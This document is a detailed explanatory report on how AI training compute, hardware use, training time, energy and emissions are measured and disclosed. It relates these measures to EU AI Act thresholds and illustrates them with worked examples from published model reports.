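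Several of the exclusions follow industry proposals. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, recommended in its *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute that discarded versions of a model and recomputed activations be left out. Activations are the intermediate results of the forward pass, which the backward pass needs again. Storing them takes a lot of memory, so developers often delete them and recalculate them later. Repeating the whole forward pass raises the arithmetic from six to eight operations per parameter per token without making the model more capable.

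Leaving out recomputation makes sense when the FLOP total is a proxy for capability, but it makes the total less useful for estimating energy, because the chips use power for the repeated work too. If the utilisation figure in the hardware method is measured on the chip, the total includes recomputation, and the developer has to subtract it.

In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) object to exclusions of this kind. They would count all the compute a project used, except what went into existing open resources or into work done only to reduce risks to society. Their strongest example is distillation, in which a "student" model learns to imitate the outputs of a "teacher", which is usually larger, so the student can gain abilities that its own FLOP total does not reflect.

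A developer that pays for access to another company's model usually can't find out how much compute went into training it, which is a practical reason to leave a teacher model's training compute out of the count. But the Commission's exclusion also covers teachers that the developer trained itself and whose compute it knows. The exclusion applies only to training the teacher. The annex does not directly address the compute used to run it, but private outputs used as training data fall under the rule on synthetic data.

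### An invented model near the threshold

Suppose a developer trains a model with 200 billion parameters, all of them active, on 7 trillion tokens. A teacher model with 500 billion parameters generated 2 trillion tokens, and the developer included the best 200 billion in the training data. The developer has not published any of the generated tokens. The figures below are in units of 10^24 FLOPs, so the upper threshold of 10^25 FLOPs is written as 10.

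| Work | All compute | Lower-tier definition | Cumulative definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training passes | 8.4 | 8.4 | 8.4 |
| Generating the synthetic data | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Recomputed activations | 2.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Failed experiments | 3.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Evaluations | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Training the teacher | 21.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 37.3 | 8.4 | 10.4 |

The model is in the upper tier only because of the synthetic tokens that the developer threw away. If the rule covered only the tokens the developer kept, the total would be 8.6. The developer could also get below the threshold by publishing all the synthetic data, because the exemption for public data applies no matter who made the data. Under the approach of Casper and colleagues, the total would be about 37, and neither change would bring the model close to the lower tier.

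The narrower definition mainly matters at the lower EU threshold of 10^23 FLOPs, where it means developers of small models don't have to trace how much compute went into their synthetic data. It also means two published totals may not be comparable, since a developer could correctly report either 8.4 or 10.4 for this model, depending on the purpose.

### The 30% margin

Developers may use any estimation method if, in their best judgement, the result is accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. They must document their assumptions and the uncertainty. The April draft presumed an approximation valid only if it changed the result by less than 5%, the figure the Frontier Model Forum had proposed. The Commission says it widened the margin because training compute is hard to estimate precisely, especially before training has finished.

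A developer that reports 9 × 10^24 FLOPs could therefore have used anything from 6.3 × 10^24 to 11.7 × 10^24. If the reported figure is between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 14.3 × 10^24, the true total could be on either side of the upper threshold. Whether the developer has to notify the Commission depends on the estimate, so a careful estimate of 9.5 × 10^24 would keep a model out of the upper tier even if the true figure were 10.4 × 10^24.

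The margin is also narrower than the average gap between the methods, which Erben and colleagues found to be a factor of 1.4. A developer that gets 1.4 × 10^25 from the hardware method and 1.0 × 10^25 from the architecture method, and reports the lower figure, is outside the margin if the higher one is right. A notification must also state the total to two significant figures, as in 2.3 × 10^25, which suggests more precision than the margin requires.

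### 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic

Computers can store a number in 32, 16, 8 or even 4 bits. Fewer bits mean less precision but faster arithmetic, and halving the bits typically doubles a chip's top speed. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever the precision. The Frontier Model Forum had asked for this rule, arguing that a model's capabilities depend mainly on the number of operations. Erben and colleagues agree, reporting only marginal differences between models trained with the same number of FLOPs at different precisions.

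The format does not affect the architecture formula, but H in the hardware formula has to match the format. If the 370,000 H100-hours in the earlier example had been 8-bit training at the same utilisation, the total would be 1.3 × 10^24 FLOPs instead of 6.6 × 10^23. An outsider who knows the GPU-hours but not the format could be wrong by a factor of two, well beyond the 30% margin.

Many runs also mix formats, for example doing most of the multiplication in 8 bits and steps that need more precision in 16. Under the April draft, developers would use a weighted average of the top speeds for these runs. The final annex mentions averaging only for different types of chip.

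The rule also weakens the link between FLOPs and physical resources. The 1,000 H100s that need 289 days to reach 10^25 FLOPs in 16-bit arithmetic would need about 145 days in 8-bit, and roughly half the electricity. Newer chips can also train in 4-bit formats. If they ran four times as fast in 4-bit as in 16-bit, a cluster with the same 16-bit speed as the H100s would cross the threshold in about 72 days.

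Equal counting is fair at 4 bits only if the model loses little quality, and the comparison by Erben and colleagues stops at 8 bits. If the loss is large, a 4-bit model would have a higher total than a 16-bit model of equal ability. But weighting operations by their number of bits would be worse, because a developer could cut its official total to a quarter by switching from 16 bits to 4. Equal counting is therefore the safer choice for a threshold meant to catch capable models.

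The rule is harder to apply to 1-bit models, which replace most multiplications with additions. Erben and colleagues suggest reducing the 6 in the formula to 0.16 for these models, based on a comparison of the energy each operation needs. This contradicts their own advice to count all operations equally, since an addition that uses little energy is still one operation. Training with integers also raises a legal question, because the AI Act defines its unit in terms of floating-point numbers and a developer could argue that integer operations do not count. The Frontier Model Forum would count them like any others.

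### Reinforcement learning

After pre-training, many developers use reinforcement learning to improve a model's reasoning. The model attempts a problem many times, software or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that about 20% of the compute for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released by a Chinese company in January 2025, was used after pre-training. They put one fine-tuning stage of Llama 3 405B at about 1% of its pre-training compute. They admit that they would not have predicted this shift a year earlier and that they know little about how companies carry out such training.

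Compute outside pre-training can change a model's tier even if it is only 20% of the total. A model with 8.5 × 10^24 FLOPs of pre-training is below the upper threshold if only pre-training is counted. If pre-training is 80% of its training compute, the total is 1.06 × 10^25 FLOPs, which is above the threshold.

The April draft listed reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's preferences guide the scoring, among the activities that count. The final annex does not mention reinforcement learning by name, so developers have to apply the general rules. The passes that update the parameters clearly count under both definitions. The attempts the model generates are private synthetic data, so generating them should count towards the cumulative total, even if the developer discards them. It is unclear whether generating them also counts under the narrower definition, because this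 step does not itself change any parameters but is necessary for the update.

Compute used to train the model that scores the attempts does not count. Compute used to run that model is not excluded, and the general rule suggests that it counts, because the scores help to improve the main model.

Generation can easily use more compute than the updates. If a developer generates eight attempts for each one it trains on, every token used for training takes 16 × P FLOPs to generate and 6 × P to learn from. If the developer applied the 6 × P × D formula to the training tokens alone, it would report just over a quarter of the compute it used.

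The hardware method is harder to apply to reinforcement learning because utilisation is often far lower during text generation than in pre-training. The model generates one token at a time, and chips spend much of that time fetching parameters from memory. Suppose a reinforcement learning stage takes 1 million H100-hours, half for generation at 10% utilisation and half for updates at 40%. The correct total is about 8.9 × 10^23 FLOPs. A developer that assumed 40% throughout would get 1.4 × 10^24, an overestimate of 60%. To stay within the 30% margin, developers need separate utilisation figures for generation and updates.

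The Commission treats later development by the same company as part of the same model and expects developers to track compute throughout the model's life. If a company releases a model below the threshold and then improves it through several rounds of reinforcement learning, it has to add the compute from each round to the original total, and the model can enter the upper tier long after its release.

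## What do hardware counts and training time add to a FLOP figure?

Two developers can report the same FLOP total after using very different hardware. *Neurograf v1* (2026) describes five small Romanian language models whose pre-training took about 9.06 × 10^21 FLOPs on four H100 chips over 59.2 days. The AI company Reflection pre-trained its Beam model on 6,144 of NVIDIA's newer GB300 chips, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). At the average pace of that run, Reflection's cluster would have finished the Romanian models' pre-training in about 85 minutes.

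Chip generation also matters. NVIDIA (2026) reports that a November 2026 speed test based on the model DeepSeek-V3 took 8.03 minutes on 1,024 GB300s and 4.14 minutes on 1,024 chips of the next generation, Vera Rubin.

### Cost, energy and cluster size

Chip type, chip count and hours together allow several estimates that a FLOP total does not, and the simplest is cost. *EngGPT2* (2026), a report on an open language model, multiplies about 250,000 GPU-hours, most of them on A100s, by an assumed €2 per hour to get €500,000. A newer chip would cost more per hour and need fewer hours, so the hourly price has to match the chip type. The estimate covers only computing, not salaries or data.

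A first energy estimate requires the power each chip draws, as well as the hardware count and training time. The Swiss AI Initiative, a publicly funded research programme, trained the 70-billion-parameter version of its open model Apertus on NVIDIA's Grace-Hopper modules, which combine a GPU with an ordinary processor. *Apertus* (2025) assumes 4,096 modules drawing 560 watts each for 90 days, which comes to about 5 million kWh. That figure covers only the modules, not cooling.

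GPU-hours alone are not enough to estimate the size of the cluster. Beam's pre-training took about 3.2 million GPU-hours, a total that 370 chips could also reach by running for a year. A regulator who wants to know which companies could soon train a much larger model needs the number of chips that ran at once. A cloud company can also confirm the chips and dates from its own records. According to Erben and colleagues, one advantage of compute measures is that cloud companies might be able to verify usage without seeing a developer's proprietary information.

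### A cross-check on Beam

The most useful calculation gives the hardware utilisation that the published figures imply. A reader works out the FLOPs from the model's architecture and divides them by the number the chips could have performed at top speed during training.

Beam is a mixture-of-experts model with 501.3 billion parameters, of which 23.4 billion are active for each token. Reflection pre-trained it on 23.8 trillion tokens in 21.9 days. For each chip's top speed, Reflection uses a figure of 2,250 trillion operations per second.

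| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FLOPs from the architecture | 6 × 23.4 × 10^9 × 23.8 × 10^12 | 3.34 × 10^24 |
| Chip time | 6,144 GPUs × 21.9 days × 24 hours | 3.23 million GPU-hours |
| FLOPs at top speed | 3.23 million × 3,600 seconds × 2.25 × 10^15 | 2.62 × 10^25 |
| Implied utilisation | 3.34 × 10^24 ÷ 2.62 × 10^25 | about 13% |

At first sight 13% looks too low, since Meta reported 38% to 43% for Llama 3.1 on H100s, according to *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026). *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a paper on filtering training data, reports 56% for much smaller runs, also on H100s. It cites a practical ceiling of about 795 trillion operations per second for an H100, or 80% of the theoretical peak, so an implied figure above 80% on H100s would almost certainly be an error. A very low figure is harder to interpret, because the developer might have trained on more tokens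 than it reported, or the chips might have been idle or slow for much of the time.

Beam's chips were idle or slow. Reflection measured an average utilisation of 18% across all the training steps it ran, and found that 77% of the elapsed time went into steps that survived in the final model. Multiplying the two gives 13.9%. Leaving out the 1.7 days when Reflection used the cluster for other work closes the small remaining gap. However, the 77% seems to allow for those days already, so rounding may explain part of the gap. Either way, the parameters, tokens, chips and days are consistent, and the FLOP figure is believable. The same check on Apertus, with 6.74 × 10^24 FLOPs and about 6 million GPU-hours, implies 32% of each chip's peak of 989 trillion FLOPs per second, which is unremarkable for a model that uses all its parameters on every token.

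The check is good at finding large mistakes. Someone who put all 501.3 billion of Beam's parameters into the formula would get 7.2 × 10^25 FLOPs, or 274% of what the chips could do at top speed. The check is much weaker against a developer that is trying to deceive, because anyone who can invent a token count can also invent a matching number of hours.

Hardware figures can also mislead readers who have nothing to compare them with. A reader who assumed an ordinary 40% utilisation would estimate Beam's pre-training at 1.05 × 10^25 FLOPs, three times the architecture estimate and just above the EU's upper threshold. The introduction to Reflection's report gives 21% utilisation in steady running and 92.3% productive time towards the end of the run. Even these figures overstate the compute by about half if applied to the whole run.

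Chip counts can also draw attention to work outside pre-training. Beam's main reinforcement learning run used about 10,500 GB300s for around four weeks, or roughly 7 million GPU-hours, more than twice the chip time of pre-training. If those chips averaged 12% of the same top speed, the two stages together would pass 10^25 FLOPs. They may well have averaged less, since most were generating text, which usually has low utilisation. But a reader who saw only the pre-training FLOPs would have no reason to ask whether the total passed 10^25.

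### Which chips belong in the count?

A form that asks for the "number of GPUs" would miss any other chips a developer trains on. Google makes its own AI chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs), and Google (2026) published speed tests on both its Ironwood TPUs and NVIDIA's GPUs. Stanford CRFM's proposed wording, "relevant hardware units", covers both, provided the developer names the chip.

The chip name has to be fairly exact. Reflection calls its chips GB300s, but the top speed it uses in its calculations belongs to a "Max-Q" version of the underlying GPU. Mixed clusters need a separate count for each type of chip. In a cluster of 500 H100s and 500 A100s, the average top speed is about 650 trillion operations per second per chip, so a reader who assumed all 1,000 were H100s would overestimate the cluster's capacity by about half.

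Clusters also change size during a run. Apertus trained on between 2,048 and 4,096 GPUs. One stage of EngGPT2's training used "up to" 512 GPUs and lasted about 20 hours. Running all 512 throughout would total 10,240 GPU-hours, but the developers report about 2,000. Either the stage averaged only about 100 GPUs, a fifth of the maximum, or one of the figures is wrong. A developer asked how many chips it used could reasonably give the maximum, the average or the final count. GPU-hours avoid this ambiguity because they account for changes in cluster size.

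Large clusters also include spare machines. Reflection's racks hold 72 GPUs each, and the company assigned 64 of them to the main job. The other eight did less important work while waiting to replace a failed machine. Its 6,144 training chips therefore sat in 96 racks containing 6,912. The cross-check needs the 6,144 figure, because the spares did not contribute to the training. The full 6,912 is closer to what Reflection needed to have available, and would be better for judging how much hardware such a run occupies.

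In reinforcement learning, chips do different jobs. For Beam, 3.9 to 5.4 chips generated attempts at problems for every chip that updated the model. A developer that counted only the chips updating the model would report 16% to 20% of the total number of chips. Reflection also changed the number of chips updating the model during the run, going through five configurations.

A developer that rents chips also has to choose whether to report the number it reserved or the number it used. If it buys access to another company's model, it may have no chip count to report. *It's All Training* (2026), a paper on training models entirely on synthetic text, lists its team's GPU-hours on H100s. That figure excludes the team's use of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which ran on Google's machines and which the paper measures in calls and tokens.

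### When does the clock run?

Failures can make the start and end of a training run harder to define. Beam's pre-training stopped and recovered 103 times in 21.9 days. Typically, the first new step came 9.7 minutes after the failure, and the cluster took about another half hour to return to 90% of its normal speed. In 19 cases, it crashed again before fully recovering.

Several training times are defensible for that stage. It took 21.9 days from start to finish, 20.2 days excluding time lent to other work, and about 17 days counting only the steps kept in the final model. Even the 17-day figure includes the slow steps after each restart, because Reflection counts them as productive time and accounts for the slowdown in its utilisation figure instead.

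Interruptions and overheads can lengthen training enough to change other estimates, such as energy use. At the speed the Apertus team measured on 4,096 GPUs, training on 15 trillion tokens would take about 59 days without interruption. The team thinks 90 days is realistic once overheads are included. The actual run lasted several months because it had early technical problems and often used fewer chips. The energy estimate of 5 million kWh is based on 90 days of training. The team's figure of 6 million GPU-hours, which excludes failures and downtime, would give 3.4 million kWh at the same power.

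Developers also differ on which work to include. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) lists GPU-hours for each stage of a model for Indian languages and excludes tests, retries, discarded runs and experimental branches. For one stage, however, the same table counts all the time the team had the cluster, including start-up and recovery, so adding up the column would mix two definitions. Whether to count experiments can matter even more. In *It's All Training*, producing the final synthetic dataset took 6,145 GPU-hours, while all the related jobs, including development runs, took 16,044.

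A reported training time can easily leave out later stages. Reflection trained Beam for 21.9 days in the first stage, for another four days on longer texts, and then for four weeks with reinforcement learning. These three stages total about 54 days, excluding fine-tuning and the stage that merged several specialised versions into one model. A developer that reported only the 21.9 days as "training time" would be counting well under half of the total.

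A hypothetical example shows how far two honest reports of the same training run can differ. A developer starts pre-training on 1,000 H100s, finds a fault in the data after six days and starts again. The second attempt takes 40 days, including five days lost to crashes and repeated steps and two days when another team uses the whole cluster. After a ten-day pause for testing, the developer spends 12 days on fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, using 500 chips.

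| Period | Chips on the project | Productive pre-training | First launch to finished model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoned first attempt | 1,000 | 0 | 6 days |
| Pre-training steps that were kept | 1,000 | 33 days | 33 days |
| Crashes and repeated steps | 1,000 | 0 | 5 days |
| Cluster lent to another team | 0 | 0 | 2 days |
| Pause for testing | 0 | 0 | 10 days |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 500 | 0 | 12 days |
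| Wall-clock time | | 33 days | 68 days |
| Chip time | | 792,000 GPU-hours | 1.2 million GPU-hours |

The second definition doubles the wall-clock time but raises the chip time by only about half, because the pause uses no chips and the last stage uses fewer. A developer should therefore report both quantities, since multiplying wall-clock time by the largest number of chips would not give the correct chip time. "Chip-days" and "days" are also easy to mix up. Neurograf was trained on four chips for 59.2 days, or 237 chip-days. The 59.2 days is the sum of five separate training runs, so it may not match the calendar time.

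The 33 days are the right period for checking a pre-training FLOP figure, since the other periods added nothing to the model at that stage. An energy estimate must also include crashes and abandoned attempts, because chips draw power during them too. A single field labelled "training time" can serve both purposes only if the developer also states what it left out.

### How MLPerf times a run

The industry already has one detailed convention for timing in MLPerf Training, a set of speed tests run by the industry consortium MLCommons. NVIDIA's DeepSeek-V3 times come from the November 2026 round. MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results* describes the measure as the wall-clock time needed to train a given model on a given dataset to a set quality. Training times vary by chance, so participants run each test several times and the organisers discard the extreme results.

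In MLPerf's early rounds, timing started when the system first touched the training or validation data and stopped when the model reached the quality target on the validation data. The rules excluded the time spent starting up the machines, because it depends on how a particular data centre works. They also excluded reformatting the data, which a developer does once and can reuse, and up to 20 minutes of setting up the model. Image tests required five runs and the others ten. The organisers dropped the fastest and slowest runs and averaged the rest.

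Parts of MLPerf's timing method would carry over to a disclosure rule. A computer can automatically log the starting point, "first contact with the training data", and a developer could use the last parameter update as the end point. The method also works when a model generates its own training data. MLPerf has timed reinforcement learning since its early rounds, when one test had a model learn the board game Go by playing against itself. In the November 2026 round, NVIDIA reported 10.44 minutes on 1,024 chips for a newer test that applies reinforcement learning to the language model Qwen3.5.

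A months-long run is much harder to time, though. The DeepSeek-V3 test took 4.14 minutes, or about 71 GPU-hours, a tiny fraction of what it would take to train such a model from scratch. If a machine fails during a test that short, the participant can run it again. Nobody repeats a run like Beam's ten times to find an average, so the reported time has to account for crashes. Leaving out start-up time makes little difference if the software starts only once, but Reflection's had to start again after each of 103 failures, so a rule needs to specify whether those minutes count.

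It is also hard to define when training ends. MLPerf gives everyone the same task and sets the quality target in advance. A commercial developer may stop when it runs out of tokens, money or time, then resume training the same model months later. MLPerf can ignore these interruptions and later stages because it compares machines doing identical work, but they make up a large part of the time and electricity that a developer is supposed to report under a disclosure rule.

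## How are the energy and emissions of training measured?

The energy figure for a training run depends on where the electricity is measured. Electricity enters a data centre from the grid, passes through backup and distribution equipment, and reaches the servers, where only part of it goes to the chips. For the same run, a meter at the grid connection can therefore record more than twice as much energy as the sensors on the chips. Few developers have readings from every point, so most published figures combine a measurement at one point with multipliers that estimate the rest.

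### From the chip to the building

NVIDIA's GPUs have built-in power sensors that software can read several times a second, so the GPU is the easiest place to measure. But a server also contains CPUs, memory, network cards and fans, and only a meter on the server's power supply captures the power used by all of these.

Metering the computing hall also counts the energy used by the switches that link the servers and by storage and management machines. Operators can meter the hall at the power distribution units or at the uninterruptible power supply, the battery system that takes over during power cuts. A meter for the whole facility adds cooling, lighting and electrical losses.

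Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimated what each step adds when a data centre runs at its peak:

| Metering point | What it adds | Multiplier | Total for each kWh used by the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | GPUs only | 1 | 1.00 kWh |
| Server | Processors, memory, links within the server | 1.53 | 1.53 kWh |
| Computing hall | Switches, management machines | 1.14 | 1.74 kWh |
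| Whole facility | Cooling, lighting, electrical losses | 1.40 | 2.44 kWh |

By these figures, the chips use only 41% of the electricity. The first two multipliers come from NVIDIA's specifications for its GB200 systems, so they may not apply to other hardware.

The last multiplier is a form of power usage effectiveness (PUE), a facility's total electricity use divided by the use of its computing equipment. At a PUE of 1.2, every kilowatt-hour of computing takes another 0.2 kWh for cooling and other overheads. Epoch AI's figure of 1.4 is for peak load, whereas PUE is usually averaged over a year. *AI, Climate, and Regulation* (Ebert, Alder and colleagues, 2024) gives a global average of 1.58 for 2023. Google's average is 1.09, according to *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025).

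Power usage effectiveness (PUE) measures the overhead of the building, not how efficiently the servers compute. It counts the electricity drawn by an idle server as computing energy. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty in AI Training* (Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) points out that the fans inside servers are counted the same way. An operator could therefore lower its PUE by moving cooling from the building into the servers, without saving any electricity.

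A site's power usage effectiveness (PUE) can depend on how much of the site is measured. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (Léobet, Lavallée and Lorré, 2026) reports a PUE of 1.21 for the warm-water-cooled H100 section of Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer. The paper's electricity figures for the whole site imply a PUE of 1.36. Using that figure would raise the energy total for the same training run by about 12%.

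### The case for metering servers

Ebert and colleagues, a group of lawyers and computer scientists, recommend measuring at the "cumulative server level", the total electricity consumed by all the servers used for the model. They compare this with metering the whole building and with metering only the GPUs.

Metering the whole building covers all of its energy use and encourages developers to choose an efficient data centre. But it is accurate only if one developer uses the whole building, and it mixes the efficiency of the cooling with that of the model and its software. GPU sensors leave out too much of the server's energy use. One argument for server readings is that they closely follow the things a developer controls, such as model size, the amount of data and code quality. The developer would report PUE separately, so readers could multiply the server reading by it to get the total or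 ignore it when comparing two models.

Many data centres can follow the recommendation, but not all. In a 2023 industry survey cited by Ebert and colleagues, 66% of data centres could track power at least by rack, but only about a third could do so for individual servers. Ebert and colleagues would accept readings from a rack or a backup power system if these covered exactly the machines the developer used.

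Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of a data center's total energy use to the energy used by all its computing equipment, including network switches outside the servers. Multiplying the servers' energy use alone by PUE would therefore leave out those switches and the energy used to cool them. With Epoch AI's multipliers, the result would be about 12% too low. Ebert and colleagues propose measuring all computing-related power, so a rule based on their proposal should state that this includes network equipment.

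When no readings exist, they suggest multiplying GPU-hours by the manufacturer's peak power, which they describe as an upper limit on server-level energy. That holds if the peak power is the server's rating, but not if it is the chip's. Newkirk and colleagues combined measurements from Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States with public benchmark data for servers that hold eight H100s. In a GPT-3 benchmark on 64 servers, each server drew 7.67 kW on average, or 0.96 kW per GPU. Using the chip's 0.7 kW rating would have underestimated the energy by 27%, while using the server's 10.2 kW rating, or 1.28 kW per GPU, would have overestimated it by 33%.

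Newkirk and colleagues built a statistical model that predicts a server's power from the computation it performs. Its average error was 11.4%, compared with 27% to 37% for estimates based on power ratings. Ebert and colleagues allow well-founded alternatives to peak ratings, and measured average power is an obvious candidate.

### From GPU-hours to tonnes of CO2

The standard estimate takes two steps:

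Energy (kWh) = GPU-hours × average power per GPU (kW) × PUE

Emissions (kg) = energy (kWh) × carbon intensity (kg per kWh)

The power per GPU should include the chip's share of the power used by the rest of the server, as it does in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021). *LLaMA* (2023), Meta's paper on its first Llama models, instead multiplied GPU-hours by the power of the GPU alone and then by PUE, so its formula leaves out the other server components.

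The European Commission's example of a model trained for 370,000 H100-hours shows how much these choices matter. Every row below uses the same number of hours. One megawatt-hour (MWh) is 1,000 kWh.

| Assumed power per GPU | PUE | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 kW, the chip's rated maximum | none | 259 MWh |
| 0.7 kW, the chip's rated maximum | 1.2 | 311 MWh |
| 0.96 kW, measured share of the server | 1.09 | 387 MWh |
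| 0.96 kW, measured share of the server | 1.2 | 426 MWh |
| 0.96 kW, measured share of the server | 1.58 | 561 MWh |
| 1.28 kW, share of the server's rating | 1.2 | 566 MWh |
| 1.22 kW, chip maximum with Epoch AI's multipliers | 1.4 | 632 MWh |

The best single estimate is probably 426 MWh. It assumes that the model trained on eight-GPU servers, that these stayed as busy as the ones Newkirk and colleagues studied, and that the data centre was fairly efficient. The measured 0.96 kW already includes a share of the power used by the network between the servers. The true energy use would be lower if the chips spent long periods waiting. The table's estimates are all for the same run, and the highest is 2.4 times the lowest.

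The electricity grid has a much larger effect on emissions. For 426 MWh:

| Grid | Carbon intensity | Emissions |
|---|---|---|
| France, 2024 | 0.022 kg per kWh | 9 tonnes |
| Austin, Texas | 0.332 kg per kWh | 141 tonnes |
| Taiwan, 2019 | 0.545 kg per kWh | 232 tonnes |

Nuclear power supplies most of France's electricity, while coal supplied nearly half of Taiwan's in 2019. Moving the run from France to Taiwan would multiply its emissions by 25 without changing its energy use. On a grid powered almost entirely by coal, assumed to emit 0.9 kg of CO2 per kWh, the run would emit about 383 tonnes. A developer that published only its CO2 emissions would therefore reveal little about how efficiently it had trained its model.

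Outsiders who do not know where a model was trained can badly misestimate its emissions. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) estimated that training BLOOM, which took place in France, emitted 220 tonnes. The published figures were 50 to 80 tonnes, and the study attributes the gap to its assumptions about BLOOM's location and electricity.

### Local grids, certificates and hourly matching

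Companies also choose how to count the clean electricity they buy. A location-based figure uses the average emissions of the grid where the data centre is. A market-based figure credits the company for its clean power contracts and certificates, even though its machines draw on the local grid.

Elsworth and colleagues report that emissions from Google's electricity in 2024 averaged 345 g per kWh by the location-based method and 94 g by the market-based method, which accounts for Google's purchases of clean energy. The 370,000-hour run would emit 147 tonnes by the first method and 40 tonnes by the second.

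The period over which a company matches its purchases to its consumption matters too. Under annual matching, solar power bought in June can offset electricity used on a winter night. Hourly matching counts only clean power that a company buys on the same local grid for the same hour. Google's data centre in Iowa in 2020 shows the difference:

| Method | Carbon intensity | Emissions for 426 MWh |
|---|---|---|
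| Local grid, no purchases counted | 0.478 kg per kWh | 204 tonnes |
| Hourly matching | 0.080 kg per kWh | 34 tonnes |
| Annual matching of all consumption | 0 | 0 |

Patterson and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, reported both of the first two figures. They also wrote that the remaining impact of Google's training was zero, because the company had bought enough renewable energy each year since 2017 to match its use. Market-based accounting gives companies credit for buying clean power, and such contracts can help finance new wind and solar farms. But a zero under this accounting doesn't mean that no power station burned fuel to supply the run.

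A location-based figure can deliberately use a location other than the one where a model was trained. *LLaMA* applied the US average of 0.385 kg per kWh to every model it compared, to estimate what each would have emitted in the same data centre. This is a sensible way to compare training methods, but it would be misleading as an account of actual emissions. BLOOM's grid emitted 0.057 kg per kWh, so using the US average makes its emissions appear nearly seven times as high.

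If a developer publishes how much energy it used and where, readers can apply whichever carbon method they prefer. They can't calculate the energy use from a market-based emissions total without knowing the company's contracts.

### Early figures for GPT-3 and BLOOM

Patterson and colleagues published some of the first detailed estimates of the energy use and emissions from training large language models. Google measured the power of the systems that trained four of its own models, and OpenAI supplied measurements for GPT-3. Training GPT-3 took 10,000 NVIDIA V100 chips and 14.8 days. At 330 watts per chip, including its share of the server, and a PUE of 1.10, the training used 1,287 MWh. At the average carbon intensity of US electricity at the time, that produced 552 tonnes of CO2 equivalent. Among the four Google models, the chatbot Meena had the highest figures, at 232 MWh and 96 tonnes.

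Patterson and colleagues wrote the paper partly to correct an outside estimate of the emissions from an automated search for a better model design. The estimate was 88 times too high. The outside researchers had assumed that Google tested full-sized models, when it had tested small ones, and that it used an average data centre. Patterson and colleagues concluded that developers should measure and publish their own figures, because others cannot reliably reconstruct them later.

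BLOOM, which has almost the same number of parameters as GPT-3, was trained on the French supercomputer Jean Zay. Its final run used 433 MWh and emitted 25 tonnes of CO2 equivalent, according to *BLOOM* (2022). That is a third of GPT-3's energy and under 5% of its emissions, and most of the difference in emissions comes from France's low-carbon grid. The final run caused only about 37% of the project's computing emissions. The rest came from work such as intermediate training runs and evaluation.

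### Manufacture of the hardware

Making chips, servers and cooling equipment also causes emissions, which an analyst can spread over the years the equipment is in use. Léobet and colleagues did this for Lucie 7B, a French open model that took 574,564 H100-hours to train on Jean Zay. For Jean Zay's H100 section, they added a year's share of manufacturing emissions to the emissions from electricity, then divided the total by the GPU-hours the section delivered. The result was 36.7 g of CO2 equivalent per GPU-hour, or 21 tonnes for the model.

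Manufacturing made up 46% of that total, including small amounts for diesel and refrigerant leaks. The share is high because French electricity is low-carbon. It is based on a ten-year server lifetime, since Jean Zay moves old machines to lighter work. With the four-year lifetime assumed in some other studies, manufacturing's share would rise to 58% and the whole footprint would grow by about a quarter.

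Their method also gives every project on the supercomputer the same energy per GPU-hour, which works out at 0.90 kWh with cooling. Newkirk and colleagues measured 0.96 kW per GPU in language-model training, which would be 1.16 kWh per GPU-hour at the same PUE. Lucie therefore probably used more electricity per GPU-hour than the average project, and its true footprint may be somewhat above 21 tonnes.

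### Failed runs and fine-tuning

The most detailed accounts of a whole development process come from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit US laboratory that builds the open Olmo models. In *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models*, Morrison, Na and colleagues (2025) recorded the power of the GPUs in one server more than once a second and scaled the result to all the servers in each run. The final runs for a series of models of up to 13 billion parameters used 913 MWh. Experiments, tests of settings and failed attempts during development used another 459 MWh. Including hardware manufacturing, emissions totalled 493 tonnes of CO2 equivalent.

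A constant power figure can also mislead, because the readings showed the chips drawing over 600 watts while training but only about 100 watts each time the software saved a copy of the model. The paper describes its totals as a lower bound because they include the GPUs' measured energy and the building's overhead, but not the rest of the server.

*The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) estimates the total power used to train Olmo 3, a family of models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, from measured GPU power. It multiplies GPU power by 1.74, based on Epoch AI's estimate, to include the other computing equipment, and then by a power usage effectiveness (PUE) of 1.2 to include data center overhead such as cooling.

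| Part of the Olmo 3 project | Energy | Emissions |
|---|---|---|
| Final training runs | 1.9 GWh | 647 tonnes |
| Development | 8.3 GWh | 2,757 tonnes |
| Generating synthetic data | 2.0 GWh | 675 tonnes |
| Manufacture of the hardware | not included | 172 tonnes |
| Total | 12.3 GWh | 4,251 tonnes |

A gigawatt-hour (GWh) is a million kilowatt-hours. Reporting only the final runs would have disclosed 15% of these emissions. Manufacturing accounts for 4% of the total, partly because electricity in Austin, where the institute gets its figures, emits about 15 times as much per kilowatt-hour as electricity in France.

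The 1.74 multiplier may be too high for this hardware because it comes from the specifications of newer GB200 systems. For the largest Olmo 3 run, it implies about 1.13 kW per GPU before cooling. Newkirk and colleagues measured 0.96 kW on H100 servers, but the multiplier also covers equipment that they did not meter. It also affects comparisons over time, because the total for the earlier models was calculated without such a multiplier. The 2026 paper describes the Olmo 3 total as roughly eight times the earlier one, but without the multiplier it would be about 2,500 tonnes, or five times the earlier one.

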